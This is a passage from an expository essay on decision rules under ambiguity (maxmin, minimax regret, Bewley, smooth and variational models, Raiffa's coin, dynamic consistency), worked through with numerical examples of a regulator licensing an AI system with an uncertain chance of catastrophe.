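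The regret rule can favor bold choices because it treats forgone benefits the same as harm. It also satisfies the full independence axiom, since mixing every option with the same extra one reduces all the shortfalls in proportion. But it violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the requirement that adding an option nobody chooses should not change the choice among the others.

The foreign-defences option shows how this can happen. At *p* = 5%, the defences are worth 40, so the maximum regret from allowing the system rises from 35 to 40, while the maximum regret from a staged release stays at 38.5. The regulator does not choose the defences, which have a maximum regret of 107, but their availability changes the decision from allowing the system to staging its release.

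Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951. According to a recollection that Gilboa and Marinacci quote, the statistician Herman Chernoff showed him that it violated this requirement. Savage briefly argued that the violation proved how good the rule was, then conceded that it was wrong and suggested building on de Finetti's work instead. That led to the theory of subjective expected utility, which Ellsberg later challenged. A regulator might reasonably disagree with Savage's conclusion, arguing that how well an agency has done depends partly on what else it could have done. But a lobbyist could then influence the decision by proposing an option that has no chance of success.

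### Incomplete preferences and the status quo

All these rules rank every pair of options. Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, dropped that requirement, known as completeness. In Bewley's model, a person prefers one option to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every prior in the set:

f is better than g if E_P[u(f)] > E_P[u(g)] for every P in C

A staged release is better than a ban at every *p* from 0.1% to 5%, so the regulator can rule out the ban. But allowing the system is better than a staged release at 0.1% and worse at 5%, so the regulator cannot rank those two. This is different from indifference, because an indifferent regulator would choose either option if it improved slightly. Here, if the value of a staged release rose from 60 − 500*p* to 61 − 500*p*, the regulator still could not rank it against allowing the system.

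Bewley added an assumption of inertia, under which people who cannot rank their options keep the status quo. In a country where companies may release AI systems until a regulator objects, this regulator would leave the system on the market and impose a staged release only if the evidence raised the bottom of the range above 2.67%. In a country where a staged release is already under way, the regulator would continue it until the top of the range fell below 2.67%. The same evidence can therefore lead to different policies in the two countries.

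If the system is currently banned, a staged release is an improvement. Allowing the system is also better than the ban at every *p* below 5% and equally good at exactly 5%, so a tiny reduction in the top of the range would make it an acceptable change too. Bewley's model, even with its inertia assumption, does not determine which improvement the regulator would adopt.

Preferences can be incomplete because of tastes as well as disagreement about probabilities, and Vierø (2021) measures incompleteness of beliefs and of tastes separately. A regulator who knew *p* exactly might still be unable to decide how many jobs or medical advances would justify a given risk to life. The value of −1,900 in the example depends on someone having already made that judgement.

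*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) shows how Bewley's model can lead to maxmin. The paper calls a choice objectively rational if the decision-maker can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince the decision-maker that it is wrong. Bewley's rule describes objectively rational choices. Since an agency usually has to decide something, it also needs a complete ranking of its options that is consistent with its objectively rational choices.

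Under their main additional axiom, which they call "caution", a constant option is at least as good as an uncertain one unless the decision-maker can prove that the uncertain one is at least as good as the constant one. The regulator can prove that a staged release is at least as good as a guaranteed 35, because it is worth at least 35 at every *p* in the range. The regulator cannot prove that it is as good as a guaranteed 36, so, by caution, the guarantee is at least as good. The same is true of any guarantee above 35, so a staged release must be worth exactly 35. By the same reasoning, allowing the system is worth 0. These are the maxmin values, and the regulator chooses a staged release.

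This gives a public agency a better reason than pessimism to use maxmin, since officials may have to defend their decisions to people who trust different experts. But the argument depends heavily on the caution axiom, which Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge is demanding. A regulator who could prove that an option was worth at least 35, and thought it was probably worth nearly 60, would still have to reject it for a guaranteed 36.

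### The smooth ambiguity model

Someone who consults two experts often trusts one more than the other. Maxmin has no place for this information. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, included it by attaching a weight to each prior:

V(f) = Σ μ(P)·φ(E_P[u(f)])

The decision-maker first works out the option's expected utility under each prior P. They then apply the function φ to each result and average the transformed figures, using weights μ(P) that express how likely each prior is to be correct. If φ is a straight line, this is equivalent to ordinary expected utility with an average prior. If φ is concave, meaning that it flattens out as expected utility rises, bad results under one prior count for more than equally large good results under another, and the decision-maker is ambiguity averse.

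Suppose the regulator gives equal weight to an expert who says 0.1% and one who says 5%, and that φ(x) = −exp(−0.05x). Allowing the system has an expected utility of 98 under the first estimate and 0 under the second. Applying φ gives −0.007 and −1, which average −0.504. A guaranteed utility of 13.7 gives the same result, so that is the value of allowing the system. The same calculation gives a staged release a value of 43.7, and the regulator chooses it. The wide gap between 98 and 0 reduces the value of allowing the system from 49, the plain average, to 13.7, while a staged release loses less than four units because its expected utility varies much less between the two estimates.

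The number 0.05 in the formula measures the strength of the regulator's ambiguity aversion. With other values, the results are:

| Ambiguity aversion | Value of allowing | Value of a staged release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (neutral) | 49 | 47.25 |
| 0.01 | 37.4 | 46.5 |
| 0.05 | 13.7 | 43.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 36.4 |
| No limit | 0 | 35 |

The last row contains the maxmin values. In a working version of the paper, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002) proved that maxmin over the same priors is the extreme case in which ambiguity aversion grows without limit. Very little aversion is enough to change the decision here, since a staged release becomes the better choice once the number for aversion exceeds about 0.0016.

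The choice also depends on how much weight each expert gets. An ambiguity-neutral regulator would allow the system if the optimistic expert had at least a 48% chance of being right. With an ambiguity aversion of 0.05, that chance would have to be about 95%. A maxmin regulator would reject the system however credible the optimist was, as long as the other expert's figure remained in the set.

The central axiom links bets on events to bets on which prior is correct, such as a bet on which of two experts is better informed. It requires a decision-maker to treat any option as a bet on which prior is correct, which pays whatever the option would be worth under the prior that turns out to be correct. An ambiguity-averse person is more cautious about these bets than about lotteries with known odds, and might consider a 20% guess about an expert's reliability much less solid than a 20% chance in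 a lottery.

The exponential form of φ also assumes that the regulator's choice would stay the same if every option became better by the same amount under all circumstances. With a different φ, a country that expected to be much richer whatever it decided about AI might tolerate more ambiguity.

For a regulator, the main difficulty with this model is justifying the weights. The probability that a particular expert is right may be no easier to justify than a probability of catastrophe. If the regulator can defend equal weights, someone may ask why it does not use the average probability, 2.55%, and maximise expected utility. Klibanoff and colleagues would answer that the decision-maker may know the weights but trust them less than the odds of a lottery. People do have this attitude, but that does not settle whether it is a good basis for policy.

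### Letting distant models count for less

Another approach starts with a single model that the decision-maker regards as the best available, and then considers how badly things could go if that model were wrong. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted this idea for economics from robust control, a branch of engineering concerned with machines that must work even when their designers' equations are slightly off. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, developed a general version:

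V(f) = min over P of {E_P[u(f)] + c(P)}

The term c(P) is a penalty that rises as P becomes less plausible. The decision-maker still looks for the worst case, but the penalty makes an implausible prior less likely to determine the result. Maxmin is the special case in which the penalty is zero for every prior in the set and infinite for all others.

Suppose the regulator's best estimate of *p* is 1% and the penalty for a model *d* percentage points away is 4*d*². Allowing the system is worth 80 at 1%, and its value falls by 20 for each additional percentage point. Counting the penalty, the worst model for allowing the system has *p* at 3.5%, which gives a value of 80 − 50 + 25 = 55. For a staged release, the worst model has *p* only slightly above 1.6%, and the value is 53.4, so the regulator allows the system. If the penalty were only 2*d*², allowing the system would be worth 32 and a staged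 release 51.9, so the regulator would choose a staged release.

These preferences need only a weaker form of certainty-independence, so the scale of a decision can matter, whereas under maxmin doubling all the benefits and harms never changes the decision. If the benefits and harms in the example doubled while the penalty remained 4*d*², allowing the system would be worth 64 and a staged release 103.8. The regulator would switch to a staged release, because the penalty would no longer be large enough to offset the additional harm.

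Hansen and Sargent's own penalty is θ × R(P‖Q), where Q is the best available model and R is relative entropy, a standard measure of how easily data could distinguish P from Q. A high θ represents confidence in Q. If Q puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and θ is 1,000, the penalty is 3.9 for considering a 2% chance and 41.3 for considering 5%. With no upper limit on *p*, allowing the system is worth 38.1 and a staged release 53.5. If θ is 2,000, they are worth 65.9 and 54.3, so the regulator allows the system. Strzalecki identified the axioms behind this version and showed how to infer its parameters from a person's choices.

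A decision-maker can weigh up several models and, separately, worry that each of them may be wrong. *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) combines these two concerns in one model. An AI regulator has reason to do the same, since the two experts may both have overlooked something.

### How much depends on the range

The choice of range can matter as much as the choice of rule, although decision theorists focus mostly on the rule. In the next table, the bottom of the range stays at 0.1% and the top changes. The last column uses equal weights on the two ends and an ambiguity aversion of 0.05.

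| Top of the range | Maxmin | Minimax regret | Equal weights | Smooth model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| 5% | Staged | Allow | Allow | Staged |
| 10% | Staged | Staged | Staged | Staged |
| 15% | Ban | Staged | Staged | Ban |
| 40% | Ban | Ban | Ban | Ban |

In three of the five rows, the rules all lead to the same decision. A maxmin regulator switches to a ban once the top of the range passes 12%, because the worst expected utility of a staged release then falls below zero. A minimax regret regulator stops allowing the system when the top of the range reaches about 5.2%, but does not ban it until the top passes 31.6%.

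Estimates of AI risk vary enough for this to matter. A quarter of the AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the probability of extinction from AI at 12% or more. Those estimates were for AI as a whole, and a single system would normally pose a smaller risk. Still, a maxmin regulator's decision can depend entirely on whether the most worried expert is on the panel.

The smooth model is less sensitive to outliers than maxmin, because it weights each expert's estimate by how credible the regulator thinks the expert is. Suppose a third expert says that *p* is 20%, and the regulator gives this expert a 1% chance of being right and divides the rest equally between the other two. A maxmin regulator would now ban the system, because a staged release could have an expected utility of −40. A regulator using the smooth model with an ambiguity aversion of 0.05 would still value a staged release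 at 33.7 and choose it.

If nobody can defend any limit on *p*, the regulator has no useful expected utilities to compare, only outcomes. Under maximin, the rule Tokson favours, the regulator considers only the worst outcome of each option. These are −1,900 for allowing the system, −440 for a staged release and 0 for a ban, so the regulator chooses the ban. Minimax regret over outcomes also leads to the ban. If there is a catastrophe, the regulator will regret allowing the system by 1,900 and staging its release by 440. If there is none, the regulator will regret the ban by only 100.

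This result depends on giving the ban a value of 0 in every case. A ban could also end badly, for instance if the system would have helped stop a pandemic. If the worst outcome of a ban were −500, maximin would select a staged release, whose worst outcome is −440. A regulator without probabilities therefore needs a complete account of how each policy could go wrong, including the policy of doing nothing.

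### Beliefs, tastes and who should supply them

Scientific advisers are well placed to judge how dangerous an AI system is, but they have no special authority over how much danger the public should accept. A legislature is in the opposite position. An agency using one of these models would therefore want to know which parts describe beliefs and which describe tastes. The utilities are tastes in every model. The other parts divide as follows:

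| Model | Beliefs | Attitude to ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin | The set of priors | The focus on the worst prior, and possibly the size of the set |
| Choquet | The capacity | Also the capacity |
| Hurwicz | The set of priors | The weight *w* on the worst case |
| Minimax regret | The set of priors | The aim of limiting the largest regret |
| Bewley | The set of priors | The preference for the status quo |
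| Smooth | The priors and their weights μ | The shape of φ |
| Variational | The best available model | The penalty, which may also reflect beliefs |

Klibanoff and colleagues object that the set of priors in maxmin can mix evidence with caution. A person may have a wide set because the evidence is poor or because they are especially cautious, and their choices do not show which. This makes it harder to divide the work between advisers, who supply the range, and legislators, who decide to guard against the worst of it. An agency could end up counting caution twice. Advisers might raise the top of the range from 10% to 15% to be on the safe side, and officials might then apply maxmin for the same reason. In the example, that would turn a staged release into a ban, although neither group thought the evidence or the law required one.

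Advisers can reduce the problem by stating a rule for including a prior, such as keeping every model that the data cannot reject at a chosen level of confidence. Such a rule works better for failures with a long record than for catastrophes that have never happened. For those catastrophes, someone has to decide which experts are credible enough to include, and under maxmin that decision can determine the policy.

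Klibanoff and colleagues designed the smooth model to keep the two parts separate, so that an analyst can change φ without changing what the decision-maker believes. The economist Larry Epstein disputed this separation in 2010, using thought experiments similar to Ellsberg's. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, a reply to Epstein, argues that the model handles those cases naturally and that the two parts remain separate.

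If it does, advisers could supply the priors and their weights, and a legislature could choose φ. Legislators would not need to understand the formula. An official could describe a policy worth 98 if one expert is right and 0 if the other is, tell them the experts are equally credible, and ask what guaranteed benefit they would accept in its place. An answer of 49 means they are neutral towards ambiguity, and an answer of 13.7 corresponds to the 0.05 in the example.

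When a law gives no such guidance, officials are likely to fall back on their own attitudes. Berger and Bosetti note in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?* that policymakers' preferences can affect whole societies, even though they are supposed to represent broader interests. Under Bewley's model, lawmakers can influence the outcome without mentioning ambiguity. By deciding whether developers need permission before releasing a system, they set the status quo that the regulator will keep when the evidence cannot settle the matter.

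## Arguments over whether ambiguity aversion is rational

A dislike of unknown odds may shape officials' decisions about AI. Lawmakers should try to correct for this dislike if it is a reasoning error, but they could write it into the rules if it is a reasonable response to thin evidence. Berger and Bosetti regard it as still an open question whether the dislike is rational. The arguments on both sides were first made about bets on urns, so they apply to AI regulators only where their premises hold.

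Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue against ambiguity aversion using a test of rationality borrowed from Gilboa and Schmeidler, two of the economists they criticise. Under this test, a decision is rational if the person would not regret it after hearing its implications explained, with no new facts added. Someone who thinks a flood caused by an earthquake is more likely than a flood fails this test, because the mistake is embarrassing once explained. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think ambiguity-averse people should feel the same embarrassment. They published the final version of their paper, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, in 2009 as *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*.

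### What consistency can and cannot show

The usual choices in Ellsberg's experiments violate Savage's sure-thing principle, so they are irrational if rationality requires following it. But Savage's axioms concern only whether a person's choices are consistent with one another, and *Rationality of Belief* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler, 2012) argues that this consistency is neither necessary nor sufficient for rational beliefs. One of its examples is a deluded student who satisfies every axiom and is certain of being a supremely gifted economist. After failing the exams, the student updates by Bayes's rule and concludes that the professors are not clever enough to see the talent.

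This shows that people can be consistent without being rational. Rationality may still require consistency, so anyone defending the Ellsberg choices still needs a reason to violate this particular axiom.

In *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances* (2016), the philosopher Richard Bradley offered a way to keep both the sure-thing principle and the choices in Ellsberg's paradox. He let people value chances for their own sake, with each extra bit of chance worth less than the one before. Suppose that a chance of winning is worth its square root, so that a 50% chance is worth 0.71. If the unknown urn is equally likely to hold 25 or 75 red balls, a bet on either red or black is worth the average of 0.50 and 0.87, which is 0.68. This person prefers the known urn for both colours while holding definite probabilities. The sure-thing principle survives because the two bets in each of Ellsberg's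 pairs no longer have the same outcome when the ball is yellow, since they pay the same money but with different chances of having won it.

Counting the chances as part of an outcome can justify ambiguity aversion only if there is a good reason to care about chances as well as results. Otherwise, almost any pattern of choice could be made consistent by adding something to the description of the outcomes. There is such a reason when two patients need the same organ, because a lottery gives the loser a fair chance and a doctor's favouritism would not. It is harder to see why someone who has lost a bet on a draw from an urn should take comfort in having known the odds.

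### Raiffa's coin

Howard Raiffa, the decision theorist who felt guilty about his own Ellsberg choices, argued in 1961 that a coin removes the ambiguity. The chooser tosses it and bets on red from the unknown urn if it lands heads, or on black if it lands tails. If a share *r* of the balls are red, the chance of winning is

½ × r + ½ × (1 − r) = ½

whatever *r* is. The unknown urn is therefore as good as the 50–50 urn. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, sharpen the point by leaving only 49 winning balls among the 100 in the known urn. The coin now gives a better chance than the known urn for every possible mix of colours in the unknown one, so choosing the known urn looks like a plain mistake.

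The standard reply is that the coin toss removes the ambiguity only if it comes after the draw. Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, points out that a person who tosses the coin before the draw ends up with an ordinary bet on one colour, and the odds are still unknown. If the toss comes after the draw, the person has an even chance of winning whichever colour was drawn.

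With a $100 prize, a maxmin chooser who evaluates the whole plan before the toss values it at $50, because the chance of winning is one half under every prior. If the same person evaluates each bet separately, each has a worst case of $0, so the average of the two values is also $0. Saito's model gives weight δ to the $50 value and 1 − δ to the $0 value, which makes the plan worth 50δ dollars. Raiffa's argument assumes that δ is 1, but someone whose δ is 0 gains nothing from tossing the coin.

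Several theorists have defended the second view. According to *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023), Sophie Bade replies that people should not change their beliefs about an urn because of an unrelated coin toss. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, go further and describe people who dislike the toss. In their example, someone who knows little about the weather abroad tosses a coin to decide whether to bet on the temperature in Athens or in Beijing. This person now has two unfamiliar climates to worry about and still ends up with an ambiguous bet.

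The coin-toss argument depends heavily on whether the chooser can be held to the result. Kuzmics and colleagues observe that an ambiguity-averse person who sees heads will want to toss again or return to the known urn. But if the chooser gives the coin and the instructions to someone else, they can't act on that wish, and it becomes hard to justify taking a 49% chance over a 50% one. The argument also depends on how the urn is filled. *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Ke and Zhang, 2020) proposes a model in which nature settles some of the uncertainty before the person moves and the rest afterwards, so tossing a coin may remove only part of the ambiguity. If a rival could fill the urn after seeing how the coin landed, tossing it would be useless.

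Raiffa's argument therefore succeeds for people who can commit to a plan, judge it as a whole and trust that the urn's contents do not depend on the toss. It shows that those who dislike ambiguity should want the coin, and that their choices will then look like those of an expected utility maximiser, but it does not show that their dislike is irrational. Kuzmics proved in 2017 that the choices of people who can randomise and commit will look this way in every decision problem.

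The coin makes little difference to the licensing example in the previous section. Allowing the system and staging its release both become worse as the chance of catastrophe rises, so neither hedges the other. A maxmin regulator with a coin would therefore still choose a staged release. Where a hedge does exist, regulators can often get it without a coin. For example, an agency that does not know which of two threats is coming can split its budget between them.

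Kuzmics and colleagues also tested whether people still prefer known odds after hearing the arguments. Each participant made one choice, some after watching two short videos. One video explained that the coin gives a 50% chance whatever the urn contains, and the other that the odds are unknown once the coin has landed. When no coin was on offer, 45% of those who saw no video chose the bet with a known 49% chance, compared with 58% of those who saw both. When the experimenters offered to toss a coin after the draw and place the bet accordingly, 37% of those who saw no video chose the 49% bet, compared with 23% of those who saw both.

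This suggests that many people endorse the Ellsberg choice on reflection and give it up when someone provides a hedge they can rely on. But the groups had fewer than 61 people each, and the rise from 45% to 58% could easily be due to chance. Among people who were not offered a coin and saw only the video in favour of tossing one, just 27% chose the known odds. What people endorse after reflection seems to depend on which arguments they have heard.

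### Paying not to know

Ambiguity aversion causes more trouble when people learn something before their final choice. Suppose the urn again holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and hides it. The chooser wins $100 if it is yellow, and must also pick red or black as a second winning colour. Before the chooser picks, the person holding the ball offers to reveal whether it is yellow.

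| Bet | Lowest expected payoff before any news | Lowest expected payoff after hearing "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Black or yellow | $66.67 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $33.33 | $33.33 |

Before learning anything about the drawn ball, a maxmin chooser prefers "black or yellow", which has a known chance of two thirds because yellow balls make up for any shortage of black ones. If the chooser then learns that the ball is not yellow, the worst case for black is that the urn held no black balls, which gives black a chance of zero. The worst case for red is that all 60 uncertain balls were black, which still leaves red with 30 chances in 90, so the chooser switches to red.

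A chooser who foresees this knows that hearing the news amounts to betting on "red or yellow", which is worth $33.33 in the worst case. Refusing to hear it keeps the bet on "black or yellow", which is worth $66.67. The chooser would therefore pay up to $33.33 not to be told.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein find this absurd. A statistician who chose not to look at the available data would be embarrassed. Economists usually explain ambiguity aversion by a lack of good information, but people who lack information ought to want more of it. An expected utility maximiser would never pay to avoid free information about the ball.

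People who do not foresee the switch can do even worse. Suppose they can have a bet on "red or yellow" for free, or pay $1 to learn whether the ball is yellow and, if it is not, choose between red and black. They pay because they intend to pick black, but when they hear that the ball is not yellow, they pick red. They end up with the same "red or yellow" bet they could have had for free, so they are $1 worse off whichever ball is drawn.

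A regulator could face the same problem with a safety test. Suppose a new AI system may have a hidden dangerous capability and cannot cause a catastrophe without it. Two experts, Clara and David, disagree about this capability. The options have the same values as in the licensing example: 100 − 2000*p* for allowing the system, 60 − 500*p* for a staged release and 0 for a ban.

| | Clara | David |
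|---|---|---|
| Chance that the capability is present | 1% | 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it is present | 50% | 2% |
| Overall chance of catastrophe | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Value of allowing the system untested | 90 | 92 |
| Value of testing it and banning it if the test is positive | 99 | 80 |

Without a test, a maxmin regulator allows the system, which is worth at least 90. Now suppose a perfectly accurate test is available. If it finds the capability, Clara's estimate of the danger rises to 50%, and the regulator bans the system to avoid the worst case. David thinks this will happen a fifth of the time, usually for no good reason, so by his estimates the test lowers the whole policy's value to 80. The regulator would give up as much as 10 units of benefit to avoid running it.

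A regulator who gave the two experts equal weight and maximised expected utility would want the test. A positive result would count in David's favour, since he thought it 20 times as likely as Clara did. The averaged chance of catastrophe would then be about 4.3%, and the regulator would choose a staged release. The test would be worth about 2.6 units. The maxmin regulator in the example updates each expert's estimates separately and doesn't consider which expert predicted the result better.

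### Which principle to give up

Marciano Siniscalchi, an economist who works on these models, agrees that it is irrational to pay for the news, switch unexpectedly and end up a dollar poorer. But he sees nothing embarrassing in foreseeing the switch and refusing to listen. In *Two out of three ain't bad*, his reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, he argues that theorists of ambiguity have to give something up and may reasonably differ about what. They would like three things, only two of which are fully compatible: to allow every kind of ambiguity aversion, to have people carry out the plans that seemed best at the start (dynamic consistency), and to have people decide only on the basis of what can still happen (consequentialism).

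Siniscalchi gives up dynamic consistency. On this view, a person refuses the news about the yellow ball because they would be unable to stick to black after hearing it, and that loss outweighs the benefit of the news. They do not dislike information itself. If people could bind themselves to a plan, information could never hurt them, because they could always plan to ignore it.

Siniscalchi adapts the urn to separate the two effects. One ticket pays $100 on red or yellow, and another pays $100 on black alone. Without news, the first ticket is better, with a worst case of $33.33. Someone who will hear whether the ball is yellow, and can commit in advance, would plan to take the first ticket if it is yellow and the second if it is not. That plan wins on black or yellow and is worth $66.67, so the news is worth $33.33. Without a way to commit, the person will take the first ticket either way,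 so the news is worth nothing.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that commitment makes sense for a smoker who flushes away the cigarettes, because a craving is a fact about the body. They think a way of reasoning about uncertainty is different because people can revise it when they see where it leads. Siniscalchi sees no objective way to separate respectable urges from disreputable ones. He argues that if people have thought about both preferences and kept them, theorists should accept that.

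For private individuals, Siniscalchi's reply seems sufficient. It is less convincing for a public agency, which can change its decision rule and has to explain itself to people who do not share its preferences. An agency that declined to test an AI system for fear of overreacting to the result would find that choice very hard to defend. It could promise in advance to stage the release after a positive test, which would make testing worth at least 90, as much as not testing. But it would have to keep that promise when one of its two experts put the chance of catastrophe at 50%.

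Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff prefer to give up consequentialism. Their chooser plans to bet on black and then updates in whatever way makes black acceptable. In the urn example, the chooser need only discard the possibility that there were fewer than 15 black balls. Once yellow is ruled out, black and red then each have a chance of at least one third, and discarding slightly more makes black strictly better.

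Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that the chooser's beliefs now depend on money already spent. Suppose that yellow wins only for people who pay extra before the draw. If the price is $30, a maxmin chooser pays it, because "black or yellow" is worth $36.67 after subtracting the price, and bets on black after hearing "not yellow". If the price is $40, the chooser does not pay, and bets on red after hearing the same thing. The remaining bets and the evidence about them are identical in the two cases.

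Siniscalchi replies that the spending is incidental, because the beliefs change according to whether yellow would have won. But he shares some of the discomfort, and gives the example of an urn with 30 red balls, at most 30 black ones and the rest yellow. A chooser who follows one of Hanany and Klibanoff's rules learns that the ball drawn is not yellow. If yellow pays nothing, the chooser still regards the chance of black as ambiguous, but if yellow would have paid the prize, the chooser acts as if that chance were exactly one half. The ambiguity therefore depends on a prize that the chooser can no longer win, although it is supposed to depend on the evidence.

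### Restoring consistency by widening the range

In *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2002) keep both dynamic consistency and consequentialism by requiring the set of priors to be "rectangular". Roughly, combining one prior's probabilities for each piece of news with another's updated probabilities after that news must give a prior that is also in the set.

In the urn example, under one prior all 60 uncertain balls are black, so there are no yellow balls. Under another, none are black, so every ball that is not yellow is red. Combining these gives a prior under which the drawn ball is certain to be red, although everyone knows that only a third of the balls are. The worst case for "black or yellow" falls from $66.67 to $0, while "red or yellow" stays at $33.33. The chooser now prefers "red or yellow" from the start and never has to switch.

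Making the chooser consistent therefore removes the preference that the model was meant to explain. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge this and conclude that dynamic consistency is problematic in some settings. They think it has no drawback in many others, such as models of financial markets in which people form beliefs about one period at a time. The problem also depends on what the chooser will learn. If the chooser will learn whether the ball is red, the original set is already rectangular and no reversal occurs.

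For the AI regulator, a rectangular set has to combine David's 20% chance that the capability is present with Clara's 50% chance of catastrophe if it is, which raises the highest probability of catastrophe from 0.5% to 10%. Without a test, the worst case is now −100 for allowing the system and 10 for a staged release, so the regulator stages the release. With a test, banning the system only if the result is positive is worth at least 80, so the regulator now wants to test.

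Neither expert believes the 10% figure, but it is not absurd, since an official who trusted David on how common the capability is and Clara on what it does would arrive at it. Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021), in *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, describe the procedure as adding imaginary experts to a panel until the set is rectangular, and recommend it as a way to combine opinions without certain regret. Ceron and Vergopoulos (2020), in *Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors*, likewise enlarge the set that the evidence supports. An agency using this approach will not avoid useful tests, but it may be far more cautious than any of its advisers.

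The difficulty remains under the smooth ambiguity model. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022) found that this model satisfies dynamic consistency and consequentialism together in fewer situations than one might expect. Al-Najjar and Weinstein do not extend their criticism to Bewley's incomplete preferences or to minimax regret, so an agency that uses either needs a separate defence.

### Beliefs that evidence cannot justify

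The main argument for departing from Savage's axioms is that the evidence can be too weak to justify any particular prior. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, argue that someone with no relevant information can only choose a prior arbitrarily. If the choice of prior makes a difference, they argue, it is more rational to admit to lacking information than to pretend to have it. On their view, rationality requires both coherent choices and justified beliefs, and people sometimes have to compromise between the two, as they do between conflicting moral principles.

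They also think that Savage's axioms are more convincing when the list of possible states comes naturally from the problem, like the colours of balls in an urn, than when a theorist has to construct it. The list for an AI regulator's problem mostly has to be constructed, because the policy may affect whether a catastrophe happens. A complete state then has to specify what would happen under each policy. With three policies and two possible outcomes for each, there are eight states, including one in which a ban leads to catastrophe and allowing the system does not. Nobody will ever observe which state is true, since the regulator can adopt only one policy at a time. It is therefore very demanding to require precise and consistent preferences among bets on these states.

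A sceptic can answer that a set of priors needs justification, just as a single prior does. If the evidence cannot show that the chance of catastrophe is 2%, it may not show that the chance lies between 0.1% and 5% either. A range is easier to defend than a point inside it, but the maxmin rule uses only one end of the range, and the evidence for that end is often the weakest.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein raise a more basic objection. Strict followers of de Finetti hold that probabilities exist only in people's minds, so there is no true probability to be unsure about. The French mathematician Émile Borel took a milder view, that the true probability of an event is the one on which the best-informed people agree. On his view, someone who doesn't know the probability has to consider that others may know more, and caution makes sense if they could take advantage, as when buying a used car. Al-Najjar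 and Weinstein suspect that people in Ellsberg's experiments apply the same caution to an urn that nobody is manipulating. Siniscalchi doubts that so many people in so many countries could be making this mistake.

If Al-Najjar and Weinstein are right, AI regulators still have a reason to be careful. A developer applying for a licence usually knows much more about its system than the agency does and profits from approval, so the agency should treat the application somewhat as a buyer treats a used car. This justifies asking what the developer is leaving out and demanding evidence, but not caution about uncertainties that the developer cannot influence and understands no better than the agency.

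### Defending a choice to others

The distinction in *Objective and Subjective Rationality* helps to show how much the argument from weak evidence proves. Al-Najjar and Weinstein use the yellow-ball example to try to show ambiguity-averse people that they are wrong. Someone like Siniscalchi, who follows every step and remains unmoved, is still subjectively rational, because nobody has convinced him that he is wrong.

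Weak evidence permits ambiguity aversion but does not require it. If the evidence allows any probability from 0.1% to 5%, nobody can prove that 2% is wrong, so a person who picks 2% and maximises expected utility is also defensible. Judging options by the worst case in the range depends on the caution axiom described in the previous section, which favours guaranteed results. Someone who rejects that axiom can agree with everything Gilboa and colleagues say about evidence and still not be ambiguity averse.

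Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, takes a position between the two camps. He agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that existing theories do not show the Ellsberg choices to be rational responses to ambiguity, but he proposes that a rational person facing ambiguity looks for robust options instead of avoiding ambiguity itself. Which options are robust depends on the alternatives, so such a person may legitimately break the usual rules of consistent choice.

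All these arguments concern people who have done the calculations correctly. None of them defends people who choose the known urn because they have trouble combining probabilities, a possibility discussed in the later section on policymakers.

### Citizens who disagree

A public body has to answer to citizens with different beliefs, and it may not be able to respect all of those beliefs. Suppose a proposed law would settle a dispute between supporters and critics of AI with a bet. If there is a serious AI disaster by 2035, the supporters will give the critics 10 units of welfare, and otherwise the critics will give the supporters 10. Running the scheme takes 1 unit from each group. Supporters put the chance of disaster at 20%, so they expect to gain 5 units. Critics put it at 70%, so they expect to gain 3. Both groups therefore favour the law, even though together they lose 2 units whether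 or not a disaster happens.

The agreement is spurious, since each group supports the law only because it thinks the other is mistaken. An official who added up everyone's expected welfare using any single probability would reject the law. An agency therefore cannot always both follow citizens' unanimous wishes and maximise their total expected welfare under one set of beliefs.

Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon (2016), in *Robust Social Decisions*, consider citizens whose beliefs are imprecise and differ from one another. They ask society to follow a unanimous preference only if it is robust, meaning that each citizen holds it under every probability they consider possible. Suppose supporters of AI put the chance of disaster between 10% and 50%, and critics put it between 40% and 80%. At 50% the supporters would expect to lose 1 unit from the wager, and at 40% the critics would expect to lose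 3. Neither group robustly favours the law, so the agency has no duty to adopt it. This principle cannot always be satisfied, and Danan and colleagues also offer a weaker one that always gives some guidance.

In the licensing example, suppose citizens agree on the values of the outcomes but hold different beliefs about the chance of catastrophe, all between 0.1% and 5%. A staged release is better than a ban for all of them, so the agency can justify rejecting the ban to the whole public. It cannot do the same when choosing between a staged release and allowing the system, because citizens who put the chance at 5% will want the staged release and those who put it at 0.1% will want the system allowed.

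Maxmin settles this in favour of the worried citizens. The duty to justify decisions to everyone doesn't support that result by itself, because an agency owes the optimists a justification too. The agency needs a further reason to give more weight to people who fear harm than to people who expect to lose benefits. One possible reason is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, but this is a moral claim about responsibility, and it would apply even if everyone knew the odds. It is also less persuasive if the lost benefits include medical treatments that would have saved lives.

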